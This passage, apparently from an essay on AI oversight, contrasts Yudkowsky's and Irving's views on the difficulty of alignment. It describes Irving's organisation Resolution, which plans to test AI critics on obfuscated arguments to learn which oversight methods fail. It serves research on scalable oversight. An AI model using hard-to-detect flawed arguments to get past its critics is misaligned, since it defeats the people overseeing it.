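Yudkowsky and Irving disagree about how hard the whole problem is, and experiments with today's critics can't settle that. If Yudkowsky is right, better critics would not be enough, because the organisations using them could not be relied on to get everything else right. If Irving is right, critics could help more. His new organisation, Resolution, plans to use mathematical models and small experiments to study obstacles such as obfuscated arguments before they appear in the most capable systems. It could then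 tell AI companies which oversight methods fail and which survive. This would mean testing critics on arguments whose flaws the experimenters know but any model would find very hard to locate.
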